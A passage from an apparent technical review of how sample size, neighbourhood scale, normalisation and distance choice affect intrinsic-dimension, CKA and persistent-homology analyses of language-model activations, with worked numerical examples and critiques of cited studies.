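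The local pattern may have little to do with language. Sampling fewer uses of a noun does not change the range of representations that a model can give it, but the neighbourhood then covers more of that range. With $k=128$, the neighbours make up about 1% of the passages for a noun with 10,000, but 64% for a noun with 200. Doimo showed that estimates come out too low when neighbourhoods extend past the edge of the data, and this bias would grow as nouns are added. It could produce the observed order even if every noun had the same dimension. The result for the one-noun set also depends on the choice of noun, because Osman and colleagues' four repetitions drew new passages but kept the same nouns.

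Between the regimes, the estimate depends on the gaps between clusters. If $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, increasing the radius from $r_{k/2}$ to $r_k$ doubles the number of neighbours within it, so the dimension at that scale is roughly $\ln 2/\ln(r_k/r_{k/2})$. If the $k$-th neighbour is 5% farther away than the $(k/2)$-th, the estimate is about 14. If it lies across a gap and is 20% farther away, the estimate is about 3.8.

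This fits what Osman and colleagues saw. Estimates for the in-between set were low in early layers, where nouns form separate clusters, and were in the high group in the last layers, where the clusters mix. Its curve had a second, sharp peak late in the network, which they attribute to the change of regime and warn against reading as a stage of processing. The finite-scale estimate also had a broader peak in the middle layers. That peak appeared in both regimes and was fairly stable across all six values of $k$, even if the Lipschitz theorem rules out a rise in the limiting dimension.

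### Nouns and prepositions

The formula also explains why nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions until Osman and colleagues matched the two classes at 25 words each. They used $k=128$ both before and after matching. In the unmatched sample, each noun ended only about 4 texts, so the noun estimate was global. Each preposition ended 233 texts on average, so the preposition estimate was mostly local. The unmatched comparison was therefore between the spread of the whole noun vocabulary and the effect of context on individual prepositions.

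In the matched sample, with 400 texts per word, both estimates are local, so the result suggests that context changes a preposition's representation in more directions than a noun's. This is plausible because, as *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* notes, function words such as prepositions have little meaning in isolation. However, Osman and colleagues show the matched comparison only for Qwen3-8B and $k=128$.

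The change of sample caused the reversal, since $k$ stayed the same. But $k$ determined whether each sample was in the local or global regime. No other $k$ would have made the original comparison fair, so answering the question about context required a new sample. Both classes would be local only with $k$ below 4, where noise dominates the distances. At $k=466$ or more, both would be global on average, but the nouns would still have the advantage of about 60 times as many different words.

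Published findings may have the same problem. Osman and colleagues point to an earlier study by Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta, who found higher dimensions for open classes of words, such as nouns, than for closed ones. Domenichelli and colleagues noted that the groups differed in lexical diversity but did not control for it.

### Conclusions that held across settings

Other studies have varied $k$ over a wide range without changing their main result. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* tests how well 46 linguistic features, such as length and the share of nouns, predict the dimension estimated for each text. The main finding is that prediction works best in the middle layers. The researchers checked this on Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B with three estimators and $k$ from 10 to 3,000. The table gives the share of variance predicted in held-out texts ($R^2$) for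 their main estimator, which uses the directions of neighbours:

| Model and layer | $k=10$ | $k=100$ | $k=500$ | $k=2{,}000$ | $k=3{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, layer 2 | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.204 | 0.374 | 0.491 |
| Pythia, layer 16 | 0.171 | 0.327 | 0.457 | 0.507 | 0.515 |
| Pythia, layer 31 | 0.076 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.248 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, layer 2 | 0.124 | 0.219 | 0.210 | 0.323 | 0.399 |
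| Qwen, layer 14 | 0.173 | 0.325 | 0.451 | 0.582 | 0.609 |
| Qwen, layer 27 | 0.136 | 0.249 | 0.396 | 0.470 | 0.523 |

The middle layer has the highest score in every column, but in Pythia the gap almost disappears at the smallest and largest values of $k$. With $k=3{,}000$ and a different estimator, Pythia's middle layer scored lowest, with 0.434 at layer 16 compared with 0.495 at layer 2 and 0.503 at layer 32. The finding is secure for $k=100$ and $k=500$, where the middle layers scored highest in both models with all three estimators.

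Noise probably explains much of the weakness at $k=10$. When density is constant, a maximum-likelihood estimate for a single point has a standard deviation of $d/\sqrt{k-3}$. If the true dimension is 20, the standard deviation is 7.6 for $k=10$ and 0.6 for $k=1{,}000$. Errors of 7.6 would hide most real differences between texts. Averaging over thousands of texts removes most of this noise, so a small $k$ is a bigger problem for one prompt's score than for a dataset's average.

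This sweep also probably stayed within the local regime. The researchers cut their texts at the end of a sentence, so most of the final tokens must be full stops or similar punctuation. In Osman and colleagues' terms, nearly all of the 15,000 reference texts end in the same few "words", and even $k=3{,}000$ may be too small to reach beyond them. The sweep shows that the result is stable among texts with the same kind of ending. The result might differ in a sample with thousands of different final words.

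*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) varied the estimator more than the scale. The study gave multiple-choice questions to a range of open models and estimated the dimension of the last token's vector at each layer. It used maximum likelihood with $k$ from 12 to 24, TwoNN, and GRIDE with the 20th and 40th neighbours. In the MLP outputs, the estimate typically rose and then fell with depth, and this pattern was not specific to one estimator. Estimates from the residual stream changed more smoothly. None of the settings used neighbours beyond the 40th. The ten datasets had between 872 and 7,600 questions, so 40 neighbours made up 4.6% of the smallest dataset and 0.5% of the largest.

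### Tests of sample size

Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, tested the effect of sample size. They sampled tokens from many texts, found the $L$ nearest neighbours of each token, ran TwoNN within each neighbourhood and averaged the results. Using the last layer of RoBERTa, an older language model, they varied the number of texts from 2,000 to 16,000 and the number of tokens from 10,000 to 100,000. The average stabilised as the samples grew, and they chose 60,000 tokens for their main experiments.

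With a smaller $L$, the estimates for individual tokens were more spread out. Ruppik and colleagues take this as evidence that different regions have different dimensions. That may be true, but TwoNN is also noisier with fewer points, so the spread would increase even if the dimension were the same everywhere.

They acknowledge that the average itself depends on the sample and on $L$, so they compare models only under identical settings. When they trained RoBERTa further on a set of dialogues, the estimates for dialogues not used in that training fell by 1.19 standard deviations. The estimates for Reddit comments and Wikipedia moved by 0.1 or less.

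A stable estimate is less reassuring in high dimensions because changing the number of neighbours $k$ barely changes the scale being tested. When density is constant, the distance to neighbour number $k$ is proportional to $(k/N)^{1/d}$, where $N$ is the sample size and $d$ is the dimension. Going from $k=10$ to $k=3{,}000$ makes this distance 300 times longer on a line but only 33% longer in 20 dimensions. Changing the sample size has an equally weak effect. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, increasing the reference set from 12,000 to 15,000 texts changed the median estimate by 0.03% for $k=50$ and 2.54% for $k=1{,}000$. In 20 dimensions, that increase brings neighbours only about 1% closer, so it hardly tests a different scale. If the data form clusters, however, even a small change in $k$ can change the distance substantially by moving the farthest neighbour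 into another cluster.

### When a sweep tests robustness

Changing $k$ can also reverse a correlation. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, studied image models rather than language models. They found that models with lower-dimensional representations classified images more accurately, and their representations were more similar to the best model's and predicted human brain activity better. These correlations were strong for small $k$, but weakened and sometimes changed sign for large $k$. Two other estimators gave the same pattern.

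To find out why, Yu and colleagues compared the 1,000 nearest neighbours of one image with 1,000 random images, varying $k$ within each group. The correlations were negative at every $k$ among the near neighbours, but were weaker and changed with $k$ among the random images. Both groups had the same number of points, so the difference came from how far apart the points were. Estimates with large $k$ had been measuring the overall layout of the images instead of the detail around each one. Yu and colleagues then used $k=50$ for some later analyses and $k=1{,}000$ for brain activity, because those values had worked best. Choosing $k$ this way tends to exaggerate the correlations.

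A sweep tests robustness if every $k$ in it describes the same kind of neighbourhood. For last-token vectors, researchers can compare $k$ with the number of texts per final word, or count how many neighbours share that word. Counting is safer for late layers, where vectors for different final words mix. Other groupings are harder to check. Osman and colleagues suggest that texts from a specialised field may also cluster together, but researchers cannot calculate the $k$ at which the kind of neighbourhood changes if the size of the clusters is unknown.

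Choosing a $k$ where the estimate is flat does not solve this problem. With 25 nouns, every $k$ from 16 to 256 is local, and with 10,000 nouns, every $k$ in that range is global. The estimate could be flat in both cases, but it would describe contexts in the first and vocabulary in the second. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* uses this method to choose one scale for each model, except for WavLM, a speech model, where it uses a larger scale for the first third of the layers than for the rest. If the estimate jumps where the scale changes, the change in scale alone may be the cause.

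When the clusters are unknown, researchers can change $k$ and the sample size together. Going from 10,000 prompts with $k=64$ to 20,000 similar prompts with $k=128$ doubles the number of neighbours but keeps them within about the same distance. If the dimension estimate changes, the smaller sample was too noisy or too sparse. If the estimate stays the same when both double but changes when only $k$ doubles, the dimension depends on scale, and the estimates at the two values of $k$ are separate findings.

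## Controlled tests of distance and normalisation

Even with the same sample and the same $k$, a point can have different neighbours under different distances. Most studies of language models use either Euclidean distance or cosine distance, which ignores length. For vectors $x$ and $y$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2-2\,\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert\cos\theta$$

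If all the vectors have the same length, both distances put every pair in the same order. They can disagree only when lengths vary.

### Long vectors and large coordinates

Vectors in the residual stream tend to grow longer with depth, as Schulte and Rügamer found. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured average vector length at five layers of three models. From the earliest layer to the latest, it grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia 6.9B and 8.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. If all the vectors in a layer grow by the same factor, their nearest neighbours within that layer stay the same. But an analyst who compares raw distances across layers, or pools vectors from several layers, will mostly be measuring this growth.

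Within a layer, a few coordinates can make up most of a vector's length. A model has massive activations if its largest coordinate exceeds 100 in size and is at least 1,000 times the median. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found them in nearly every model they tested. They typically occur in a few fixed coordinates and on a few tokens, such as the first token of the prompt or a punctuation mark.

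A large coordinate with a similar value for every input makes all the vectors point in similar directions, which is one source of anisotropy. For example, a model might represent four inputs as A = (110, 3, 4), B = (110, 4, −3), C = (90, −3, −4) and D = (90, −4, 3). In the last two coordinates, A and B are at right angles, and A and C point in opposite directions. Yet the cosine similarity of the full vectors is 0.998 for A and B and 0.995 for A and C, because the first coordinate dominates the calculation.

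### What each treatment can change

Scaling the four vectors to unit length does not change their cosine similarities, because cosine similarity ignores length. Centring, which subtracts the mean (100, 0, 0), turns A into (10, 3, 4) and B into (10, 4, −3), and lowers their similarity to 0.80. If the first coordinate had been 100 for every input, centring would have removed it and the similarity would be 0. Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, lowers the similarity to 0.33, but it gives a coordinate containing only noise as much weight as any other.

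The model's own layer normalisation is a further option. The version in Llama divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight $g_i$:

$$x_i\ \mapsto\ \frac{g_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With equal weights, this would have the same effect as scaling to unit length. Unequal weights also change the angles. For instance, weights of 2 and 1 raise the cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) from 0 to 0.58. Attention and the MLP also have separate weights, so "after normalisation" can mean two different things within one layer.

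| Treatment | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Scale each vector to unit length | Euclidean distances and neighbours, dimension estimates based on them, CKA | Cosine distances and neighbours |
| Subtract each coordinate's mean | Cosine distances and neighbours | Euclidean distances and neighbours, dimension estimates based on them, CKA |
| Standardise each coordinate | All of the above | Correlations calculated one coordinate at a time |
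| Leave out the first token | Results for all tokens of a prompt or for mean-pooled vectors | Results for last tokens alone |
| Measure after Llama's layer normalisation | All of the above except last-token results' independence from the first row | Cosine distances, if all learned weights are equal |
| Rescale a finished distance matrix linearly | The size of the distances | RSA with ordinary or rank correlation |

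The entries on distances also apply to persistent homology, which uses only distances. An unchanged result is evidence of robustness only if the treatment could have changed it.

### The first token and low entropy in middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied a matrix containing the vectors of all the tokens in one prompt. Earlier work had found that the entropy of such matrices drops sharply in middle layers, meaning that a few directions dominate. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and $\alpha$ a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others align with it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ satisfies

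$$\sigma_1^2\ \ge\ M+\alpha R$$

The squared singular values add up to $M+R$, so if $M$ is much larger than $R$, one direction accounts for nearly all of the total and the entropy must be close to zero. For example, 99 vectors of equal length at right angles to one another have an entropy of ln 99, or 4.60. Adding a first-token vector 1,000 times as long, at right angles to them all, lowers the entropy to 0.0015, although the other 99 vectors are unchanged.

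In six models, the entropy fell at the same layers where the first token's vector became extremely long. To test whether the long vector caused the drop, the researchers removed the first-layer MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. They interpret the low entropy as compression that the model uses to organise its processing. However, the proof does not show that the other tokens' vectors become less varied. An analyst could check this without altering the model's computation, as the experiment did, by leaving the first token out of the matrix.

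Using only the last token's vector avoids this problem, but mean pooling does not. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the first token's vector has length 1,000 while the others have length 1. The first token then contributes a vector of length 10 to the average, and the others together contribute at most 0.99. If two such prompts share the same first token and the other tokens' contributions are at right angles to it, their cosine similarity is at least 0.98, even if those contributions point in opposite directions in the two prompts.

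### The jump at the final normalisation

Most current models normalise the residual stream once more after the last layer, before predicting the next token. If a plot includes this normalisation only for the last layer, its values can jump there because of the normalisation rather than the layer's processing. Such a plot is easy to make by accident because, for Llama-type models, the Hugging Face Transformers library returns vectors from each layer but applies the final normalisation only to the last layer's.

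The jump can be large. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's relative size falls from over 1,000 to under 10 near the end of the network. In the 100-token example, a ratio of 10 gives an entropy of 2.98, and scaling all the vectors to the same length raises it to 4.61 without changing their directions. The final normalisation may also help explain why Schulte and Rügamer found steady average cosine similarities at every layer except the last.

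A check at one layer does not rule out this problem at other layers. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted vectors from Llama 3.2 3B with two software libraries and found an average cosine similarity of 0.999998 between the two sets of vectors. That test used layer 11 of 28, where neither library applies the final normalisation.

### How one outlier changes CKA

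CKA subtracts the mean of each coordinate, so a large coordinate that is constant across inputs has no effect on it. But one unusual input can have a very large effect, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved. They compared a centred set of vectors $X$ with a copy in which some of the inputs had moved a distance $c$ in one direction. If $S$ is the group that stayed in place and $\rho$ is its share of the inputs, then as $c$ grows,

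$$\mathrm{CKA}\ \to\ \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathrm{mean}_{S}(x)\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}_{X}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$$

The participation ratio (PR) is $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions. It is roughly the number of directions across which the variance is spread.

CKA ignores the mean, so moving every input except one is equivalent to moving that one the opposite way. For a single outlier among $n$ inputs, the first factor is $1/(n-1)$. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25 and an outlier whose original vector had typical length, CKA approaches 5/9,999, or 0.0005, as the outlier moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved.

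CKA can also overstate similarity. If the same input is an extreme outlier in both systems, CKA approaches 1 even if the systems represent the other inputs very differently, because the outlier dominates both sets of inner products. Two models could therefore look almost identical if the comparison includes a first token with massive activations. Davari and colleagues note that earlier work had traced high CKA between layers of large image networks to a few dominant inputs.

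Moving a whole group of points can also lower CKA without affecting how well a classifier separates the groups. Davari and colleagues proved that the classifier's boundary and margins can stay exactly the same. They also retrained an image classifier to make the CKA between its layers as high or as low as possible. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% with high CKA and to 85.4% with low CKA. These experiments used image networks, and moving a single point lowered CKA substantially only when the point moved very far. In language models, massive activations produce similarly large displacements without any intervention.

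### A multilingual comparison

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested four scores meant to measure how far a model shares representations across languages. They used 21 models and ten languages. To check the scores independently, they trained each model further on English tasks and measured transfer, meaning its accuracy on the same tasks in other languages.

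| Score | What it compares | Rank correlation with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Interlingual local overlap (ILO) | The languages of each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine distance | 0.90 |
| Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) | Each coordinate's values on translated sentences | 0.84 |
| Mixture-model dominance | Clusters in the directions that hold 98% of the variance | 0.52 |
| CKA | Inner products between sentences | 0.14 |

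Random pairs of vectors had average cosine similarities between 0.86 and 0.99, and Holmström and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this anisotropy. The evidence for this explanation is strongest for mixture-model dominance. In every model with a high score, two directions held 98% of the variance at the layer where the score peaked. A classifier using those two directions identified the language no better than chance, but one using the directions that the method had discarded was 96% to 99% accurate. The method therefore made languages appear mixed after removing the information that separated them. The multilingual model XGLM-4.5B and the mainly English OPT-6.7B also both had a dominance score of 0.03, although their transfer scores were 0.55 and 0.41.

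The explanation for CKA is less convincing. Holmström and colleagues argue that the shared direction inflates CKA scores, but CKA subtracts the mean, which removes any shared offset. Large coordinates that vary between inputs are a more plausible cause, because centring does not remove them, as in the four-vector example. ANC weights all coordinates equally and did much better than CKA on the same sentence vectors. The two scores also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of weighting.

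Centring changed ILO by only 0.003 on average, even though it can change a point's cosine neighbours. ILO was the only score whose link with transfer remained statistically significant within model families. However, both ILO and transfer depend on how closely languages mix locally, which may favour ILO in this test.

### Twelve small models and a correction that could not work

Jeong compared how twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters represent 21 emotions. For each emotion, Jeong averaged the last-token vectors of several short passages and subtracted the mean over all emotions, then used RSA to compare the models' cosine distances between emotions. Jeong separately measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity of twenty neutral sentences. It ranged from 0.491 in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to 0.997 in the base Gemma-3 1B.

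Across five model families, the instruction-tuned models had similar emotion geometry, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. Gemma-3's base model correlated at only about 0.2 with every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version. Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by subtracting a constant from each model's distance matrix and dividing by its standard deviation. This had no effect, because it preserves the order and relative spacing of the distances, which determine both rank correlation and ordinary correlation. For example, distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 might become 0, 1 and 3. To change the correlations, a correction has to act on the vectors before the analyst calculates the distances, for example by removing their dominant directions.

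Jeong recommends reporting anisotropy with each similarity score and treating scores as unreliable when anisotropy exceeds about 0.95. That threshold does not fully explain these results. The instruction-tuned Gemma-3 had an anisotropy of 0.982, yet it correlated at 0.53 to 0.63 with the instruction-tuned models of the other families. Also, subtracting the mean emotion vector had already removed any offset that all the emotions shared.

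Numerical precision is another possible cause. Owen and colleagues ran Gemma-3 models with 32-bit numbers because the models' activations exceed the range of the 16-bit format that Jeong used. Jeong's calculations for the Gemma-3 base model produced invalid values from about layer 12 onward. Jeong's reported scores come from layer 9, where the values were still valid, but Jeong acknowledges that a rerun at a different precision is needed to separate the model's geometry from numerical error.

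### Short vectors and inflated dimension estimates

Unusually short vectors can also distort results. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) examines the table of starting vectors that a model looks up for its tokens. Some of these vectors are so short that they lie close to the origin. In a high-dimensional space, two ordinary vectors of length 1 are nearly at right angles, so they lie about 1.41 apart, but each is only about 1 away from the short vectors. The nearest neighbours of an ordinary vector are therefore short ones, all at nearly the same distance.

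If a vector of length 1 has two nearest neighbours at right angles to it, with lengths 0.10 and 0.11, they lie at distances of 1.0050 and 1.0060 from it. The one-point TwoNN estimate is then about 963. This estimate depends on the cluster near the origin and hardly at all on how the ordinary vectors vary.

Kataiwa and colleagues reported that the dimension of Pythia's table grows with model size. Using maximum likelihood with $k=5$, Quemy reproduced their estimates, which rise from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, the estimates were between about 10 and 17 at every size. Scaling all vectors to unit length gave a similar range. Across eleven models' tables, removing a random tenth instead raised the estimate by 6% to 10%, so the smaller sample did not cause the drop.

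Scaling vectors to unit length does not always work. For GLM-4.7, removing the shortest tenth of vectors lowered the estimate from 71 to 18, but scaling to unit length raised it to 90. Quemy notes that 485 of this model's vectors have almost no length and share one direction, so scaling turns them into a dense clump. Quemy writes that the clump lowers the estimate, but the reported estimate rises. The formula would give an increase if the clump supplied several neighbours at nearly equal distances.

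These results cover the whole vocabulary, including tokens that never appeared in training. Real prompts rarely contain those tokens, so estimates based on such prompts may be less affected. Quemy did not test vectors from later layers.

### Conclusions that normalisation left unchanged

In models without a group of very short vectors, normalisation makes little difference to the table's estimated dimension. Quemy's estimate for Gemma-4 was 13 both before and after scaling the vectors to unit length.

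Kumar and colleagues tested whether normalisation affected a claim about shape. They asked three models to add and multiply, and fitted curves to the vectors for quantities such as a digit or a carry. They then checked whether each curve belonged to that quantity or came from a related one. They judged that 18% of the shapes belonged to the quantity itself when they used raw vectors, and 19% when they scaled the vectors to unit length. A helix with a changing radius was the best-fitting type of curve both before normalisation (399 of 479 cases) and after it (394 of 474).

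Individual results were less stable than these totals. Sixteen cases passed all four of the study's tests with raw vectors, sixteen with unit-length vectors, and fourteen when the direction associated with the answer token was removed. These 46 passes came from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity, and only five combinations passed in all three settings. The finding that most shapes come from related quantities is therefore much better supported than a claim about one quantity at one layer.

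Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, measured the participation ratio at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The trends with depth were very similar for raw vectors and vectors scaled to unit length, although scaling made the estimates for Mistral more consistent. Scaling can change the participation ratio, so this agreement is evidence that vector length did not produce the trends.

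### Does length carry information?

Scaling may discard information that the model uses. Haim and McNamee tested this on 1,000 Wikipedia passages by checking whether distances between vectors tracked differences in the model's next-token predictions. When the vectors came from different tokens, angular distance tracked these differences in late layers, but Euclidean distance did not. When every vector came from a final full stop, both distances tracked them better in deeper layers. The choice of distance therefore matters most when a sample mixes different tokens.

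On questions such as which month comes four months after July, they also changed the direction of the last token's vector to one typical of a different answer, keeping its length. In late layers, this shifted the model's prediction towards that answer. Changing only the length had no clear effect at any layer. This does not rule out every role for length, because the new length was the average for another answer and may have been close to the original.

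Haim and McNamee suggest that length may control how confident the final prediction is. Their formula leaves out the final normalisation, which cancels almost any change in length. Length can still matter earlier in the network, because attention and the MLP add their outputs to the unnormalised stream, and a long vector is harder for later layers to redirect. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 10 by only about 6 degrees.

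A vector's length can also help show whether its token was under-trained. Researchers had confirmed by prompting that 97 GPT-2 tokens were under-trained, and Quemy found that 50 of them were among the tenth of tokens with the shortest starting vectors. An analyst looking for such tokens would lose this evidence by scaling every vector to unit length.

A model can depend on massive activations even when their values are nearly the same for every input. When Owen and colleagues set these activations to zero in Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.26 to 18,441 on Wikipedia text. Replacing them with their average values left it at 7.26. In Falcon-2 11B, setting them to zero raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28. An analyst comparing inputs therefore loses little by removing the constant part of these activations, but an explanation of how Llama 3.2 3B works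 has to include them.

For claims about which inputs lead to similar predictions, the evidence favours angular distance in late layers, especially when the tokens differ. For claims about how the residual stream changes from layer to layer, vector length is part of what the analyst wants to describe. If a study claims only in general terms that two representations are similar, neither raw nor unit-length vectors are clearly the right choice, and the result should hold with both.

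## Controlled tests of topological analyses

Persistent homology is computed from the distances between points, so changing the distance measure or the sample can change every bar in the barcode. This is easiest to see on a shape whose topology is already known.

### One ring of points

Six points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so neighbouring points are 1 apart. When the distance threshold reaches 1, neighbours join to form a loop. At √3 ≈ 1.73, points two steps apart also join, and the loop fills in. Apart from the bar that never ends, there are five component bars ($H_0$), each running from 0 to 1, and one loop bar ($H_1$) running from 1 to 1.73.

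Most studies reduce the bars to a few summaries, such as their number, average length and persistence entropy. Persistence entropy has the same formula as the von Neumann entropy that Schulte and Rügamer calculated, except that each $p_i$ is one bar's share of the total length. It reaches its maximum, $\ln m$, when all $m$ bars are equally long. The table shows how five changes affect the ring.

| Points | Component bars | Mean length | Entropy | Loop bar |
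|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, radius 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.61 | 1 to 1.73 |
| Twelve, radius 1 | 11 | 0.52 | 2.40 | 0.52 to 1.73 |
| Three, radius 1 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.69 | none |
| Six, radius 10 | 5 | 10 | 1.61 | 10 to 17.3 |
| Six, radius 1, plus an outlier 18 away | 6 | 3.83 | 0.87 | 1 to 1.73 |
| The same seven, divided by the largest distance | 6 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.05 to 0.09 |

The first three rows describe the same circle with different numbers of points. Every summary changes with the number of points, and with three points there is no loop. Enlarging the circle changes the bar lengths but not the entropy. Adding the outlier nearly quadruples the mean length of the component bars but leaves their median length at 1.

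Cosine distance also depends on the position of the origin. If the ring is centred on the origin, the loop persists from a cosine distance of 0.5 to 1.5. If the centre moves to (10, 0), the points' angles fill only a short arc and the loop disappears. Anisotropic activations resemble the off-centre ring, so an analyst using cosine distance has to decide whether to subtract the mean first.

### What the stability theorem covers

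Researchers often call persistent homology robust to noise because of a theorem by Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, give the version for point clouds. Suppose every point in each of two clouds $X$ and $Y$ has a point of the other within distance $\delta$. Then

$$d_B\big(\mathrm{Dgm}(X),\mathrm{Dgm}(Y)\big)\le 2\delta$$

A diagram (Dgm) plots each bar by its start and end. The bottleneck distance $d_B$ between two diagrams is the largest shift in any start or end when their bars are paired to make that shift as small as possible. If every point moves by at most $\delta$, the starts and ends of the bars move by at most $2\delta$, and only bars of length $4\delta$ or less can appear or vanish. For example, if no point of the six-point ring moves by more than 0.05, the loop must remain, starting between 0.9 and 1.1 and ending between 1.63 and 1.83.

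The theorem guarantees much less when the sample changes. Going from six points to three leaves each deleted point at distance 1 from its nearest remaining neighbour, so $\delta=1$. Any bar up to length 4 may then vanish, so losing the loop is consistent with the theorem. A single unusual prompt that appears in only one of two samples can also make $\delta$ so large that the bound is just as uninformative.

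Changing the distance measure has a similar effect. The bars' ends move by no more than the largest change in any pairwise distance, but switching the off-centre ring from Euclidean to cosine distance shrinks some distances from 2 to under 0.02, so the bound allows large movements. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of short bars. A tiny movement can add any number of them, which changes the count and can change the entropy.

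Small noise in each coordinate can also move a point a long way when there are many dimensions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 moves a point by about 0.18 in two dimensions but by about 8 in 4,096, which would obscure a ring of radius 1. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) tests this on noisy circles. With Euclidean distance, tens of dimensions were enough to severely impair detection of the loop. With spectral distances, which are computed from a graph joining each point to its neighbours, the loop could be detected in more than ten times as many dimensions before this method failed too.

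Athreya and Rosen cite the theorem as a guarantee for small changes to the set of inputs. They also compared ten different sets of 200 photographs, using cosine distance and an image classifier with ten classes. In the last layer, the number of components at the first threshold they examined ranged from 18 to 52. After they removed the smallest clusters, it was 9 or 10 every time. In a separate test, the unfiltered count rose from 23 with 250 photographs to 464 with 2,000. The filtered count therefore describes the classifier much better than the unfiltered count, at least for samples of 200.

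### Controls on a study of training

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, used topology to follow four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters through further training. They trained each model to be helpful, harmless, or both, and saved checkpoints at regular intervals. At each checkpoint, they took last-token vectors for 250 prompts of each type, drew 64 subsamples of 160, and computed the bars with Euclidean distance. They measured change between consecutive checkpoints with a Wasserstein distance, which pairs the loop bars of the two checkpoints and combines the shifts in their ends into one number.

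The researchers report that most of the change happens early in training, and their tests support this well. They shuffled the order of the checkpoints 2,000 times and recalculated the share of change in the first third. The real share was significantly higher than the shuffled ones in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training objective. They also repeated the early phase of training for three of the models with new random seeds and found nearly the same rise and fall.

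It is less clear whether topology was needed to find it. The centre of the cloud, its total variance and the average distance between points all showed the same early burst. Malhotra and colleagues point out that these simpler measures soon returned to baseline while the loop measure stayed high. But none of the simpler measures tracks how far individual points move. If points keep shifting in different directions, the centre and overall spread can stay the same while the loop bars change. Measuring how far each prompt's vector moves on average would test this explanation.

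Another control was a cloud of random Gaussian points with the same sample size and number of dimensions. It produced about 238 loops, so a large number of loops is not evidence of structure. Its component bars had an entropy of 5.07, which is close to the values for the trained models and is the maximum for 160 points ($\ln 159=5.07$). The entropy is this high because random points in many dimensions are almost equally far apart. In 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate, typical distances are 90.5 ± 1, so the component bars all have nearly the same length.

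This weakens the interpretation of entropy as richness. Malhotra and colleagues found that entropy fell in the three base models and rose in Phi-3, the only model that had already been instruction-tuned. The contrast between base and instruction-tuned models therefore depends on Phi-3 alone. Malhotra and colleagues describe the rise as enrichment, but a cloud with higher entropy is also more like random points. They accept that entropy alone is uninformative and rely on how all 41 of their summaries change together. A random cloud with the same variances and correlations as the activations would be a stricter comparison for those summaries, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

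The controls also limit the claim that different training goals leave different topological traces. With one run per goal, a permutation test is impossible because swapping the labels cannot change the total separation between runs. Three seeds per goal make the test possible, since the nine runs can be divided into three groups in 1,680 ways. During the early phase, runs grouped by goal were no more separated than runs grouped at random in any of the three models tested ($p$ = 0.92 or higher). Malhotra and colleagues found that the goals separated mainly at the end of training, but the extra seeds covered only the early phase, so the final differences could partly reflect variation between runs.

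Testing the subsamples as if they were independent would have hidden this problem. Two random subsamples of 160 prompts from the same 250 share about 102 on average. Malhotra and colleagues show that treating all 64 subsamples as separate observations greatly exaggerates statistical significance, so they base their main conclusions on one average per checkpoint.

They also suggest that topology reveals changes that behaviour does not. Refusal rates in the base models stayed at around 2% to 3%, but the models' next-token predictions did change. The topological peak came five steps before the peak in predictions in five of nine comparisons, and at the same step in the other four. They saved checkpoints only every five steps, so this is weak evidence that topology changes first.

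### Separating clean from altered inputs

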